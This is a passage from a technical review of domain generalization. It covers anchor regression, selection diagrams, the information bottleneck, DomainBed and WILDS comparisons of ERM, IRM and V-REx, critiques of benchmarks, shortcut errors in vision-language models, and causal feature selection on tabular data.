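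Existing robust methods do not abstain. *Anchor regression* minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts in the training directions, up to a chosen strength. In the example, it gives $X_2$ a weight of 1 at any strength, so it has the same worst-case risk as ERM. In simulations with test shifts only in the training directions, its risk levelled off as the shifts grew, while the risk of ordinary regression kept rising. When the test shifts also included new directions, both risks rose much more steeply than that of the predictor that accounts for what is unknown.

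A test on gene-expression data from single cells gave a similar result. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. The test data mixed knockouts of that gene with knockouts of the other two, in varying proportions. When the test data contained only the familiar knockout, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method, had the lowest error. Once some unfamiliar knockouts were included, both did worse than ordinary regression. The new predictor then did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar knockouts. The comparison also included invariant causal prediction, but not IRM or V-REx.

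The full guarantee holds again if every test shift lies within the span of the training shifts. The best robust predictor can then be computed even if parts of $\beta^*$ remain unknown, because it does not depend on them. Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can show how far and in which directions it has shifted. In the example, they would reveal the shift in $X_2$, but not whether $Y$ changes with it.

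### What a causal diagram or a few labels can add

A researcher who knows that $X_2$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause can rule out the second explanation and use $X_1+X_2$ safely. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim show how to use such knowledge systematically. The researcher draws a *selection diagram*, a causal diagram that also marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ between environments. An algorithm then searches for the highest risk a given classifier could have in any new environment consistent with the diagram and the training data.

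When all variables have finitely many values, the search can cover every possible mechanism. For instance, a binary $X$ can affect a binary $Y$ in only four ways: $Y$ is always 0, is always 1, copies $X$ or reverses it. Any mechanism, however complicated, amounts to a random choice among these four, and a hidden common cause makes that choice correlated with $X$. So the algorithm only has to search over probabilities. For images, neural networks take the place of the mechanisms, and the bound is exact in the limit of infinite data.

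One of their examples has ten binary causes. The label is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable flips it 20% of the time. In training, a variable $W$ indicates almost perfectly whether the label was flipped. Another variable, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise. A classifier that uses the causes and $W$ is nearly perfect in training but no better than guessing in a test environment where $W$ is pure noise. A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Using $Z$ as the prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever happens to $W$, because according to the diagram the mechanism that generates $Z$ does not change. The best invariant feature here is an effect of the label, so a method that looks only for causes would miss it.

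The same search can train a classifier. The procedure, *causal robust optimization*, finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, retrains on all the environments generated so far, and repeats. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim applied it to Colored MNIST with a diagram that lets only the colouring mechanism change. The first generated environment linked green almost perfectly with label 1, so the next classifier relied on colour, and its worst-case error rate was close to 1. The second environment reversed the link. A classifier trained on both had to ignore colour, and its worst-case error rate was about 0.25, far below the rates given earlier for IRM and ERM. No classifier could do better, because 25% of the labels are noise. The researchers point out that the comparison is unfair, because the other methods did not have the information that colour was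 the part that might change. If a new environment also changed how digits receive their labels, the diagram would be wrong and the bound of 0.25 would no longer hold.

A few labelled examples from the new environment can replace some of this knowledge. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider linear regression with a list of candidate predictors, each trained on plentiful old data and each invariant under some assumption about what has changed. In the example above, the candidates would be $X_1+X_2$ and $X_1$. If the best candidate beats the others by at least $\Delta$ in the new environment, the number of labelled examples needed to find it is of the order of

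$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\Delta}.$$

No algorithm can reliably work with substantially fewer labels, even with unlimited old data. Choosing by ordinary cross-validation may take a number of labels proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. With the shift of 3, the risks of the two candidates differ by 8 or 10, so a handful of labels would be enough. When the candidates differ only slightly, the causal knowledge may bring no gain over learning from the new data alone. The positive result also requires that the inputs have not shifted too far from those in training.

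### When the invariant feature takes new values

Even a model that uses only the right feature can lack information about it. Let a single invariant feature $x$ determine the label. In every training environment, the inputs lie between 0 and 4, with label 0, or between 6 and 10, with label 1. Consider two classifiers:

- Rule A predicts 1 when $x$ is at least 4.5.
- Rule B predicts 1 when $x$ is at least 5.5.

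Neither classifier makes an error in training. Both satisfy the IRM constraint if risk means the error rate, and the V-REx penalty is zero for both. In a new environment where every input equals 5, they disagree on every example, so one of them is always wrong. A compromise threshold, such as 5, is also a guess. If the true threshold is 5.5, the compromise misclassifies every input from 5 up to 5.5.

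The rules disagree only in the gap, because both are simple thresholds. A more flexible classifier might return to predicting 0 above $x=12$ and still fit the training data. With several invariant features, even two linear classifiers can disagree far outside the training range. Their boundaries can cross at a small angle between the two classes, so the region where they disagree widens with distance from the crossing.

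*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) considers labels determined by a linear boundary in the invariant features, apart from a constant rate of label noise. It proves that if the training values of those features are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary, every deterministic algorithm has an error rate above the noise rate in some environment with the same labelling rule. Adding training environments does not help as long as the gap remains.

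Linear regression avoids this problem because its labels carry more information than class labels, which show only which side of the boundary an input lies on. If $y=2x$ in training, two different values of $x$ are enough to determine the line, and the line gives the right answer at $x=5$ or $x=1{,}000$. This works only if the relation is a straight line. A curve that follows $y=2x$ up to $x=10$ and then flattens out would fit the training data just as well.

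*Support overlap*, introduced earlier as causal support, restores the guarantee in classification. Under this condition, a new environment may change how often the values of the invariant features occur but may not add new values. In the example, this would exclude inputs between 4 and 6, so rules A and B would be equally good. An increase in graph size can introduce new input values of this kind.

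Vuong and colleagues base their analysis of necessary and sufficient conditions on this requirement. They also assume that an input, such as an image, never leaves the causal feature ambiguous in a way that matters for the label. Under these assumptions, a predictor that is optimal in every training environment generalizes if any one of three further conditions holds. The first is that its representation depends only on the causal feature. The second is that the training environments together cover every combination of causal and environmental features. The third is that the predictor remains optimal under every transformation of the training data that leaves the causal feature unchanged, such as replacing a photograph's background with any other.

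ERM fails on Colored MNIST even though all combinations of digit and colour occur in training. This is consistent with the coverage condition because Vuong and colleagues assume that the environmental feature provides no information about the label beyond what the causal feature provides. In Colored MNIST, colour does provide extra information, so no single predictor is optimal in both training environments.

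Vuong and colleagues add a second necessary condition, that the representation keep all the information about the causal feature. Methods designed to meet one of the sufficient conditions can violate this one. For example, iterative feature matching would violate it by discarding body shape because the herds differed in age. Vuong and colleagues see this as one reason such methods often fail to beat ERM, and why combining several separately trained models, which tends to preserve more information, often does better.

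### New backgrounds and the information bottleneck

Even with support overlap for the invariant features, ERM and IRM can fail if the environmental features take new values. Let $s$ be 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and let $g$ be 1 for a green background and 0 for a beige one. The background matches the animal most of the time, at a rate that varies between training environments. The rule "cow if $s+0.9g\ge0.95$" is right for all four combinations, so it makes no errors in any training environment. If a new environment contains camels on backgrounds greener than any in training, with $g=2$, their score is 1.8 and the rule classifies them all as cows. The rule "cow if $s\ge0.5$" is still right. Ahuja and colleagues prove that neither ERM nor IRM can be relied on to choose the second rule over the first.

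One proposed method adds a criterion based on the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a representation should keep as little information as possible beyond what it needs to predict the label. Among the predictors that are accurate and invariant in training, the method chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much its values vary. If backgrounds match animals 90% of the time, the score $s+0.9g$, which combines shape $s$ and background $g$, takes four values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. The shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit. The background alone also has 1 bit but is wrong 10% of the time, so the method chooses the shape. In practice, the method adds the variance of the model's output to the training objective, because entropy is hard to minimize directly.

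Ahuja and colleagues prove that the bottleneck works for new values of the environmental features if, in training, those features were a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise. The invariant features must still satisfy support overlap. The bottleneck can't distinguish rule A from rule B, because both give the same outputs on all training data.

A preference for simple representations cannot replace the invariance constraint. In the original Colored MNIST, colour is simpler than the shape of a digit and predicts the label better in training, so the preference favours colour, and only the invariance constraint excludes it. Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both when it is unclear whether the invariant features contain all the available information about the label.

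Their experiments only partly test the theory. In a ten-class version of the coloured digits, each digit had its own colour. In one training environment, every image had the matching colour. In the other, 90% did and the rest had random colours, as did all the test images. ERM reached 60.3% accuracy and IRM 61.5%, and adding the bottleneck raised both to 71.8%. A network trained on images with no link between colour and digit reached 99.0%.

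Training did include about 2,000 randomly coloured images, or roughly 20 for each combination of digit and colour, so the support covered every combination. The bottleneck may instead have helped by speeding up learning. For a two-feature example like the one above, Ahuja and colleagues prove that gradient descent with ERM eventually stops relying on the background, but very slowly. With a matching rate of 90%, ERM still gives the background at least 9% as much weight as the shape when the bottleneck version has reduced that ratio to 0.1%.

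A test using photographs of objects on coloured backgrounds is closer to the theorem's case, because the test backgrounds had colours absent from training. The bottleneck raised ERM's accuracy from 22.7% to 31.7%, and IRM's from 18.5% to 25.1%, though IRM's results varied widely between runs. On the original Colored MNIST, IRM reached 67.0% without the bottleneck and 67.7% with it, but only when the researchers chose the settings using data from the test environment. When they used the training environments instead, ERM, IRM and both bottleneck versions all scored between 16% and 20%.

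### Mixtures of training environments and beyond

Some new environments contain nothing that training lacked and differ only in proportions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, compare these with environments that go somewhat further. They describe a new environment as a weighted combination of the training distributions,

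$$P_{\text{new}}=\sum_e\lambda_eP_e,\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e=1 .$$

In *interpolation*, all weights are at least zero, so the new environment is a mixture of the old ones. In *extrapolation*, weights may fall as low as $-\alpha$, an idea from the paper that introduced V-REx. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other, and the countries have equal shares of cows, then between 80% and 90% of the cows in any mixture stand on grass. With $\alpha=1$, the range widens to between 70% and 100%. Reaching 10%, as in the reversed test environment of the first section, requires $\alpha=7$.

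When a new environment is a mixture of the training environments, its risk is the same weighted combination of the training risks. The worst mixture for any predictor is therefore always one of the training environments, and preparing for a single new mixture only requires minimizing the largest training risk. To find a difference in difficulty, Rosenfeld and colleagues give the learner a long sequence of $T$ new environments and let it update its parameters after each. They measure its *regret*, the total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. The loss in each training environment must be strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

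For interpolation, the best possible algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to $\log T$. ERM, retrained on all environments seen so far, achieves this rate. Its average regret per environment therefore falls towards zero, and no other method improves on its worst-case regret by more than a constant factor.

Negative weights are harder to handle because subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another can leave a loss that isn't bowl-shaped. In one example from the proofs, with $\alpha=1$, the training losses are $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\beta^2/2$. Twice the first minus the second is $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which has a local minimum at zero but falls without limit for large $\beta$. If an opponent can choose each environment after seeing the learner's parameters, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret vanishes. If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, a guarantee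 is possible in principle, but achieving it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time on all problems unless P = NP.

The extra difficulty is mostly computational. Given a tool that can minimize such irregular surfaces, ERM with random noise added to its objective has regret proportional to $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. Over 10,000 environments, ignoring constants, the average regret would be about 0.01, compared with 0.001 for mixtures. Both guarantees are relative to the best fixed predictor, so the regret can be small while the loss is large if every predictor does badly on the sequence.

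Neither kind of combination includes the cases from earlier in this section. If no training environment contains an input of $x=5$, that input has probability zero in every weighted combination, with or without negative weights. Likewise, if every cow in training wears an ear tag, so does every cow in every combination.

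## Invariant methods and ordinary training on held-out image domains

The usual test of generalization on images leaves one domain out. For example, a researcher trains a model on photographs, paintings and clip art and tests it on sketches, then holds out each of the other domains in turn and averages the accuracies. A sketch of a dog keeps the dog's outline but loses its colour and fur, so a model can succeed only if it relies on something like shape. Sketches also differ from the training images in ways that those images never differ from one another, so the test resembles the cases in the previous section.

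By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for this test, but had used different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine methods on it, including ERM and IRM. The version published in 2021 has fourteen methods, and V-REx is one of those added. Two of DomainBed's seven data sets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of digits. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reports a similar comparison, describes the other five as follows.

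| Data set | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | art paintings, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four existing image collections |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clip art, product images, real-world images |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | wild animals at four camera locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | six styles, from clip art to quick drawings |

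For these five, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. They then trained it further with each method, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. Trying more than 20 made little difference. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total.

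### Choosing settings without test data

Someone has to choose one of the 20 networks, but the images that would show which is best come from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. If sketches are the test domain of PACS, for example, those images are sketches. DomainBed compares three rules for making the choice.

*Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and picks the network that is most accurate on them. This makes sense if sketches resemble the training images. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on two of the three domains and tests on the third, leaving out each domain in turn. It then trains a network on all three domains with the settings that had the best average accuracy. This rule assumes that old and new domains are drawn from one distribution, as Dwork and colleagues assume in their bound on the number of environments.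 *Test-domain validation* uses labelled sketches, so it is not a fair way to measure generalization, but it shows how much a poor choice of settings lowers accuracy. To limit the advantage of using these labels, DomainBed allows only one check per combination of settings, at the end of training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule contains an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

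### What DomainBed found

The table gives average accuracies in percent under training-domain validation. CORAL, the feature-matching method introduced earlier, had the highest average of the fourteen methods.

| Data set | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
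| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average under any selection rule, and that no improvement is statistically significant. The first claim is slightly too strong, because in their results with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL scored 65.0% and ERM 63.2%.

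IRM and V-REx trail ERM by about a point, nearly all of it due to DomainNet. On the other six data sets, V-REx averages 0.1 points above ERM and IRM a quarter of a point below. Their DomainNet results also varied much more between repetitions than ERM's. The table gives little reason to think that the penalties usually do harm, but it shows no general benefit.

An invariant method can tie with ERM because model selection chose a weak penalty. Most of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, and the random search includes weak penalties. If stronger penalties lower accuracy on the training domains, training-domain validation will tend to select a weak one, and the resulting network is trained almost as it would be under ERM.

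Under test-domain validation, which removes this bias, IRM reached 67.7% on Colored MNIST, against 57.8% for ERM. But on the five data sets without digits, which include pictures of animals and furniture, ERM still averaged 65.0%, V-REx 62.5% and IRM 60.6%. A poor choice of settings can therefore explain IRM's failure on the coloured digits, but not its failure to improve on ERM in the other five data sets.

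Network size mattered more than the method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on those five data sets from 58.0% to 63.3%. Chen and colleagues compared 22 methods on the ResNet-18, and on OfficeHome they report 60.6% for ERM, 58.0% for IRM and 59.5% for V-REx. All three scores are well below those for the ResNet-50, but the gap between ERM and IRM is similar, at 2.6 points compared with 2.2 on the ResNet-50. Across the five data sets, ERM ranked 11th of the 22 methods, V-REx 15th and IRM 20th.

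### Later comparisons

Having more environments has not made IRM outperform ERM on real images. WILDS is a collection of data sets with shifts that occur in practice. One of them, iWildCam, contains animal photographs from 324 camera locations. Chen and colleagues reproduce scores from the public WILDS leaderboard, where IRM has an accuracy of 59.8% on iWildCam and ERM has 71.6%. On microscope images of cells from 51 experimental batches, IRM scores 8.2% and ERM 29.9%. On tumour images from five hospitals, IRM scores 64.2% and ERM 70.3%, though these scores vary by several points from run to run. Different teams submit to a leaderboard, so the comparison is less controlled than DomainBed's.

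The method of Chen and colleagues outperformed ERM on the tumour images, reaching 91.0%. It randomly alters the style of the network's internal features and requires the features that describe the object to stay the same. The random changes add variation that the training environments may lack.

General improvements to training also help. SWAD favours solutions where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. In the figures that Chen and colleagues collect, it raised ERM's average accuracy on the five DomainBed data sets from 64.2% to 66.9%. CORAL with SWAD reached 67.3%, so CORAL's feature matching added only 0.4 points.

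In October 2025, Yu, Li and colleagues still wrote in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ERM. They cited earlier studies, including DomainBed, rather than a new comparison of IRM and V-REx on recent networks. The evidence on those two methods therefore still comes largely from ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues' own experiments tested techniques for predicting a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled images. Reliable predictions would provide another way to choose among models without test labels. With 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets, they found that most existing techniques work well on artificially corrupted images but generally fail on natural shifts.

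Some recent work no longer seeks one predictor that suits all domains. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) proves that, for a class of additive models, a predictor that does not know the domain has unavoidable excess risk whenever the domain changes the correct scores. The lower bound on this risk grows with the variance between domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies features that are stable in some training domains but not in all. As the training domains become more varied, a method that keeps only what they all share may discard useful information about shape. The paper tests this on digits constructed so that their rotation and colour correlation both change between environments.

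### Whether the test domains punish environmental features

DomainBed would be weak evidence against invariance if its test domains never made environmental features harmful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that, outside Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how they relate to labels. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains a distinction drawn in later work between *diversity shift*, where test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, and *correlation shift*, where an environmental feature's relation to the label weakens or reverses. *OoD-Bench* (2022) classifies PACS and VLCS under diversity shift. IRM and V-REx, however, are designed for correlation shift.

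Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this into a general objection. If a benchmark penalizes reliance on environmental features, the models that exploit them best should do well in familiar domains and badly in the unseen one. But on many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar domains are also more accurate in the unseen one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*.

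A small calculation shows how the pattern can arise even when a correlation changes. Suppose that in training, given the label $y=\pm1$, an invariant feature and an environmental feature are independent, each with mean $y$ and variance 1. The best training rule adds the two features. In the test domain, the environmental feature has mean $my$.

| $m$ at test | Rule using both features | Rule using the invariant feature |
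|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The rule that uses the environmental feature is still better when that feature loses half its strength. Ignoring the feature is better only when $m$ falls below about 0.41. This agrees with the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that the non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test domain. The calculation also shows a flaw in training-domain validation, which always selects the rule that scores 92.1%, even when that rule fails.

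Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to expose reliance on environmental features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They then audit the leading data sets and find that most still show accuracy on the line. They argue that ERM does best on these benchmarks because the benchmarks don't penalize its reliance on environmental features. They list the few data sets that meet the conditions, and recommend building new ones around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

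However, this pattern does not always reveal an environmental correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with an added environmental correlation and added label noise. Accuracy in familiar and new domains moved in opposite directions only when the networks fitted the noisy labels completely. This did not happen when the correlation was present without label noise. For models trained on clean labels, the two accuracies may therefore rise together along a line even if the data set contains an environmental correlation.

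Average accuracy can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. The images in each group share recognizable content, and a group sometimes makes up more than half of the test set. The search would be expected to find some such images because it selects for them, but chance alone is unlikely to produce coherent groups that large. So some benchmarks that look harmless on average contain harmful correlations, and a method that improves accuracy on the affected images could lose as much on the others.

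A theory by Zhou and colleagues offers a further reason for the poor results on DomainBed. In Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the environmental signal is simple and shifts strongly, which suits methods that compare environments or groups. The theory predicts that invariant and environmental features are harder to separate in DomainBed's other data sets, where the shifts are subtler and spread over many dimensions. If that is right, better test domains alone would not make the penalties work.

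*Spawrious* (2023) introduced a benchmark designed to lower the accuracy of models that rely on environmental features. It contains 152,064 generated images, and the link between class and background changes at test. In its harder form, groups of classes exchange groups of backgrounds. Using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, leading methods of the time stayed below 70% accuracy on the hardest versions. On the older Waterbirds data, a method given each image's group had reached 90.5% accuracy on its worst group.

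### What the network learned before the test

A second objection is that the held-out domain may not be truly unseen. A ResNet-50 in DomainBed has already been trained on more than a million photographs before it is trained on PACS, so when photographs are the held-out domain, they are missing only from the last stage of training. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that the standard protocol may leak information about the test data, and note that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights.

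ERM's scores by domain fit this suspicion. They come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

| Held-out domain | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs or real-world images | 97.2% | 76.6% |
| Product images | – | 75.8% |
| Art | 84.7% | 61.3% |
| Cartoons or clip art | 80.8% | 52.4% |
| Sketches | 79.3% | – |

Accuracy is highest where the test images most resemble ImageNet. But photographs may also be easier to classify than drawings, so the table can't show whether the higher accuracy comes from that or from the resemblance. A cleaner experiment would keep the network, method and test domain fixed and vary only whether the pretraining data contained images similar to the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest instead that performance in new domains depends mainly on how accurate the pretrained network was on ImageNet.

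Networks such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web, make the problem worse because their pretraining data almost certainly included sketches and clip art. A high score on held-out sketches is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning on photographs taught the model anything invariant. It is equally weak evidence against IRM, because IRM and ordinary training start from the same network, and its pretraining can make their results look alike.

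If pretraining covers every domain that matters, ERM is enough for a practitioner who doesn't care where the accuracy comes from. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen argues that training on very large data sets doesn't guarantee accuracy in deployment, because environmental correlations remain a problem in some critical uses.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

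*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether broad pretraining removes such correlations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model may infer rain from a person's umbrella even though the sky is clear.

Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse, which has 124 kinds of misleading correlation, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

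In June 2025, fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on the real images, below the 41% expected from guessing, though they answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly. They included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores do not describe the models of late 2026. The scores also somewhat exaggerate the weakness, because the selection started from one model's errors. The synthetic images are a fairer test, and the best model, o4-mini, scored 51% on them.

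Yang and colleagues then ran the experiment most relevant to unseen environments. They fine-tuned two smaller models on some kinds of correlation and tested them on other kinds. The table shows the models' accuracy on real images with unfamiliar misleading features and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
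|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some misleading correlations clearly helped with others. An invariance penalty doesn't provide this benefit, because it acts only on features whose relation to the label varies in training. The synthetic set was ten times as large as the real one, which may account for much of its advantage. The test covered only about 25 held-out kinds of correlation, but the gains of around 40 points are far larger than the variation between runs.

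Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. The models could also have improved by learning to avoid tempting answers, because the most tempting answer is wrong in every misleading example. This would make them do worse on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right, and both models did do worse. Without any training, an instruction to watch for misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the real images from 16% to 42% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only two points.

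Whichever explanation is right, the benefit depends on how often misleading images occur. Fine-tuning on synthetic images would raise overall accuracy only if questions with misleading images made up at least about 30% of the total for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

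## Causal features and all features on tabular data from new places

On photographs, an invariant method has to discover the invariant features itself, so when IRM fails to beat ERM, the fault may lie in the penalty and not in the idea of relying on stable causes. Tables allow a more direct test because their columns have names, such as age, occupation or blood pressure. A researcher can pick the likely causes by hand and train an ordinary model on them alone. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and compared these models with ones that used every column.

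### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The wider set of *arguably causal* features adds those that the label may also affect and those whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise are arguably causal, because they influence diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are *anti-causal*, meaning that diabetes contributes to them. State of residence and survey year fit none of these groups.

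Each task has its own kind of environment, and most of the tasks and divisions come from TableShift, a benchmark for tabular data. The "new place" is sometimes a region and sometimes a group of people:

| Task | Held-out environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | people without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
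| Voting | the US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | people classed as overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For every feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each. They chose the settings using validation data from the training domains, without any data from the new environment.

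### What the comparison found

On all 16 tasks, the full feature set gave the best accuracy in both the familiar and the new environments, to within the error bars. The arguably causal features also did better than the causal ones on all 16. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. The differences vary greatly in size. Nastl and Hardt plot accuracies in the new environment over a range of about one percentage point for diabetes and about twenty for income.

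*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives average accuracies for the same feature sets on TableShift tasks that are also in the earlier study. Each cell shows the percentage in familiar environments, then in new ones.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
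| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

These are averages over five random settings, so the low figures for IRM and V-REx partly reflect bad settings. For XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features adds 6.8 points in new environments, and including the remaining features adds only 0.3 more. The neural network, Group DRO and V-REx do slightly worse in new environments when the remaining features are included. The averages are strong evidence against using only the few undisputed causes, but only weak evidence for adding features that have no plausible effect on the label.

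Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.3 points in new environments with the causal features and by 8.2 with all features. In Nastl and Hardt's own results, the full set had a significantly smaller drop on seven tasks. The causal set had a smaller drop only for death in hospital, where its models predicted the majority label. Such a model's accuracy is the share of patients with that label, so a small drop means that the share changed little, not that the model learned a stable relation.

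Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar environments, and on two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features raised accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks.

On the eight tasks with enough training environments for IRM and V-REx, neither method improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of one of the two causal selections on three tasks, and the same was true of V-REx on four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a causal representation or may predict poorly.

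Algorithms that search for causes in the data seldom found any. Invariant causal prediction found a cause on one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links from tests of conditional independence, found causes on four of 14 tasks, and FCI, a version that allows for hidden variables, found them on one of 14. Some of the features they identified as causes were effects. For example, PC listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

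Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random feature subsets on each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil solves a problem in an online learning tool. The winning subsets all left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. This skill is a cause of whether the pupil succeeds, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones.

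### Why an unstable symptom can still help

Kostin and colleagues, in their 2026 work on adapting to a new environment, use an example that makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let $Y$ be the severity of a disease with two causes and two symptoms:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+U_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+U_3+t,\qquad X_4=Y+U_4 .$$

The causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. In the new environment, the symptom $X_3$ is higher by $t$ at the same severity, and both causes are higher by $t$ on average. In training, $t=0$. The best rule in training adds all four features and divides by three. Its mean squared error is $\tfrac13$ in training and $\tfrac13+t^2/9$ in the new environment.

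| Shift $t$ | All features | Both causes | Both causes and $X_4$ | $X_1$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
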